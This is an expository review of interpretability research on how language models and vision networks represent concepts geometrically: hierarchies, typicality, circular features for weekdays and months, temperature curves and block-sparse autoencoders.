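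Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and whitening removes the large shared directions that would otherwise make many words similar. So the idealised result still holds approximately.

Park, who co-wrote the paper, replied with new controls. The first replaced each category's parent with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. This is a fair answer to the claim that everything in a large space is perpendicular. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child would be −0.71, not zero. The second control shuffled the word vectors but kept the child's words on the parent's list. The right angle remained, as the calculation predicts, so the original test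 couldn't distinguish the effect of meaning from that of overlapping word lists.

In the third and most informative control, Park estimated parent and child from word lists that no longer overlapped. The right angle disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The vectors for mammal words that were not used to estimate "animal" must therefore contain the animal direction, which is evidence of a real hierarchy.

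The simplices have no comparable support. Park describes the contribution there as a definition that leads naturally to such shapes. Park measured a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, so they were slightly similar. The definition makes it hard for them to be opposite because it requires a value of zero on "sadness" for every word that isn't a sadness word, including both *joy* and *gravel*. Putting joy and sadness at opposite ends takes a scale, such as valence, rather than a yes-or-no category.

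*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy without requiring concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. It traces the geometry to how often words appear near each other in text, first in word2vec and then in language models. Suppose dog and cat have a similarity of 0.6, as do robin and eagle, while any mammal and bird have a similarity of 0.2 and each word has a similarity of 1 with itself. After centring, the strongest principal component separates mammals from birds, with a strength of 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The next two each have a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and can separate dog from cat and robin from eagle. PCA therefore finds the broad split before the finer ones. On the axis from dog to cat, both birds are at zero, halfway between the two mammals.

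### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues covered only the last step and words that are single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied earlier layers and longer names, such as *Babe Ruth*. Their hierarchies cover locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. For each level of each hierarchy, for example from city to country, they estimated a linear map

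$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

from the activation for the child (Osaka) to the activation for the parent (Japan). Running the map backwards from Japan gives a vector for "part of Japan" among the activations for cities. To classify a city, they chose the country whose vector had the largest dot product with the city's activation. They tested each map on branches it hadn't trained on, such as Asia and Africa after training on the other continents.

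In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics and up to 93% for organisations. The team then edited activations, for example by subtracting "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany". After the edits, the model gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. Unlike the isolation score for cities, this score doesn't measure what else changed, so these edits don't show that the levels are separate.

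The method mistakenly put the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next. It correctly classed a dolphin as a cetacean, but then classed cetaceans as fish. Sakata and colleagues had kept only facts that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the errors probably come from the maps. Each level has its own map, and nothing forces the maps' outputs to form one branch of a tree.

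The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, which is few compared with the 3,000 to 5,000 numbers in an activation but many for a grid. If the 263 places at the country level formed a simplex, they alone would need 262 dimensions.

A map trained on one domain could often find parents in another, but edits made with it mostly failed, so each domain seems to affect the model's answers through its own subspace. Sakata and colleagues argue that the shapes inside these subspaces are nevertheless alike. On a measure of difference in shape, two hierarchies were 1.88 apart on average, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a collection of ordinary nouns. However, the hierarchies' vectors had all gone through the maps, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the activations, which could account for part of the gap.

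### Robins, penguins and yellow shovels

A tree usually treats membership as yes or no, but people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Park and colleagues' ideal bird vector can't represent this difference, because every bird has the same value on it. Suppose instead that *robin* had a value of 1 and *penguin* 0.6. Adding the vector five times would multiply the odds of *robin* against *penguin* by $e^{5 \times 0.4}$, or about 7.4. So if a direction records typicality, moving along it to make "bird" more likely also changes the odds between one bird and another.

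Park and colleagues expect real models to deviate a little from the ideal. If the deviations followed typicality, a column with graded values could describe them. Shani and colleagues (2026) compared language models with classic psychological ratings and found that the models roughly reproduced people's categories but not how people ranked the members of each category by typicality.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether sparse autoencoder features recover human categories better than a model's full activations do. The team listed the features that were active for each word when it appeared in a sentence like "This is a robin." They treated two words as similar if the words shared a large proportion of their active features. Grouping words by this similarity recovered the human categories no better than using the full activations did. To measure typicality,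 the team ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name. For most categories, the correlation with people's rankings was close to zero.

The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The method also counts each feature as on or off, which discards how strongly it responds, and typicality might show in that strength. The test used people's ratings as the standard, without asking the model whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird, so the model's features might still match its own judgements.

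A second experiment used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. If features work like cells in a table, *yellow shovel* should keep all the features of *shovel* and add some for *yellow*. Wide autoencoders trained on artificial data behaved this way, but in the language model, Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives switched off features of the noun. Some of this may be reasonable, since a yellow shovel may well be a beach toy. But if a noun's active features change with each adjective, they can't serve as a row of fixed properties.

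### Features that go in a circle

A one-dimensional column fails for weekdays too, but not because a value is missing. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it in one of two ways:

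- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are the paper's example.
- The parts are never active together. "Breed of dog" can split this way, with a separate direction for each breed.

By this definition, an ordinary category can still be split into yes-or-no features, possibly many, but a circle can't be split in either way.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to search for such features. A circle is hard for an autoencoder to represent with two features because a feature's strength can't be negative and the sparsity penalty discourages having several features active at once. Many features that each cover a short stretch of the circle incur a lower penalty than two that must combine. Neighbouring stretches have similar directions, so the team grouped features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.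 Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, they found circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the group responded.

Two scores measure how close each group comes to being reducible. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two axes under any rotation. It would be zero for independent parts and was 0.95 bits for weekdays. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. Parts that are never active together would put many points in such a band, because one part is zero whenever the other is active. The share was 48% for weekdays. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. The team had already picked out the circles by eye, and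 it is unclear what most of the other high-ranking groups represent.

### Turning Monday into Thursday

Circles are useful for arithmetic that wraps around. The model can work out "four months from November" by rotating 120 degrees to March, whereas on a straight line it would reach a fifteenth month.

Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 10 and 8, about as many as expected from guessing, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

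In the two larger models, the team intervened on the activation for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from its first five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to the point for another day or month, and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. The position on the circle is therefore enough to determine the answer, although the model may also use other information when it is available.

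They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, not on either coordinate alone. In a separate test, phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" fell on the sides of Monday nearer to Sunday and Tuesday, respectively, so the circle also seems to represent time between the named days.

### Two perfect columns with no meaning

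Months show why good predictions aren't enough. Put the 12 months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, and describe each with two columns.

| Month | θ | cos θ | sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| February | 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| April | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| July | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| October | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| November | 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 |

The columns are at right angles, and across all 12 months their values are uncorrelated. The similarity of two months is

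$$\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The formula gives 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for opposite months. If a judge compares months by this formula, which depends only on their distance in the year, the two columns reproduce every similarity exactly. For January, February and June, they correctly give June as the odd one out.

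Calling the first column "winter to summer" and the second "spring to autumn" would be arbitrary. Adding the same angle to every θ leaves the differences unchanged, so any rotation of the axes works equally well. For example, an axis from February to August works just as well as one from January to July. PCA doesn't single out a pair of axes either, because the months vary equally in every direction of the plane.

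The columns are also not independent, although they are uncorrelated. If the first column is 0.87, the month must be February or December, so the second column can have only two values. Even at the best rotation, knowing one column gives 1.58 bits of information about the other.

Requiring non-negative loadings, as SPoSE does, doesn't settle the matter. Three columns can describe the months without any negative values:

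$$x_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\bigl(1 + \cos(\theta - 120^\circ k)\bigr), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

The columns peak in January, May and September, and each falls to zero six months away from its peak. Multiplying two months' loadings column by column and adding the products gives $2 + \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. The 2 is the same for every pair, so it cancels in SPoSE's formula for odd-one-out choices. The peaks could equally be in February, June and October, or at any other three points 120 degrees apart. All these versions predict the same choices, and they have the same sparsity penalty because each month's loadings always add up to 2.45. Someone who sees December, January and February at the top of the first column will call it "winter", but that label depends on an arbitrary choice of peaks. Every month loads on at least two columns, unlike the apple and the spanner, which each load on one.

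A grid can therefore reproduce judgements perfectly and still not be interpretable. Here the angle is the meaningful quantity, and representing it takes the whole plane. Emotion words can also form a circle, but ratings of valence and arousal provide outside evidence for particular axes. For months, a model's own ratings of each month's warmth could support an axis from winter to summer, though calendar arithmetic would give no reason to prefer that axis.

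### A scale without a direction

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that a single column isn't enough for temperature in Gemma 2 2B, even though temperature doesn't wrap around. They made vectors for 18 water words, such as *ice* and *boiling water*, and for temperatures from −20 to 110 °C. They calculated a "move" from a colder concept to a warmer one, such as from *icy water* to *boiling water*, by subtracting the colder concept's vector from the warmer one's.

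If the model had a single "warmer" direction, all moves would point roughly the same way. The average cosine between two moves was only 0.16 for the water words and 0.24 for the temperatures. The moves in each group still share a weak common direction. With 49 moves per group, these averages mean a typical move has a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with the mean direction.

Water and Celsius temperatures correspond, but they don't share directions. The move from *icy water* to *boiling water* is nearly perpendicular to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C, and the average cosine between such matching moves was 0.07. *Boiling water* and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest autoencoder features. But when two water moves are similar, the matching Celsius moves tend to be similar too. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the team shuffled the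 labels. Cowley and colleagues suggest that temperatures lie along a curve, so "warmer" points in different directions at different places on it. They haven't tested whether the model uses this arrangement when it compares temperatures.

### Methods that look for whole subspaces

If a concept needs a plane or a curved region, a method that returns single directions will break it into pieces. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun of the interpretability company Goodfire describe an autoencoder that returns groups of directions, called blocks. In its basic form, it approximates an activation as

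$$x \approx \sum_{b} D_b\, z_b$$

where the columns of $D_b$ are the directions in block $b$, and $z_b$ lists the activation's positions along them. Only the blocks with the longest $z_b$ stay active, and all the directions in an active block can contribute. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change the length of $z_b$, so this rule chooses subspaces without favouring any axes within them. The positions can also be negative, which allows two directions to describe a whole circle.

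The team first mixed artificial data from known curved shapes. The blocks recovered these shapes much better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder, even when the team picked the autoencoder's best directions for comparison. The same principle improved two other recent methods, MFA and SMixAE.

They then applied the method to DINOv3, a vision network, and found about 32,000 blocks. Each block had room for 16 dimensions, but most used only two to four. One block responds to arches, and positions within it run smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, changing the position inside one block produced pretzels with different twists. These pictures show that positions inside a block affect the output, but they are selected examples.

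Researchers had long known that InceptionV1, an older network, contains neurons for curves at particular angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that covers the full circle of angles. Some of its directions follow the full turn of 360 degrees, while others repeat every 180 degrees or less. This explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down, which had long been a puzzle.

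However, the number of dimensions in a block doesn't show whether they form a single concept. Latitude and longitude also fill a plane, but Engels and colleagues would split them into two features. Their tests could show which of the 32,000 blocks represent single concepts and which contain several simple columns that happen to be active together.
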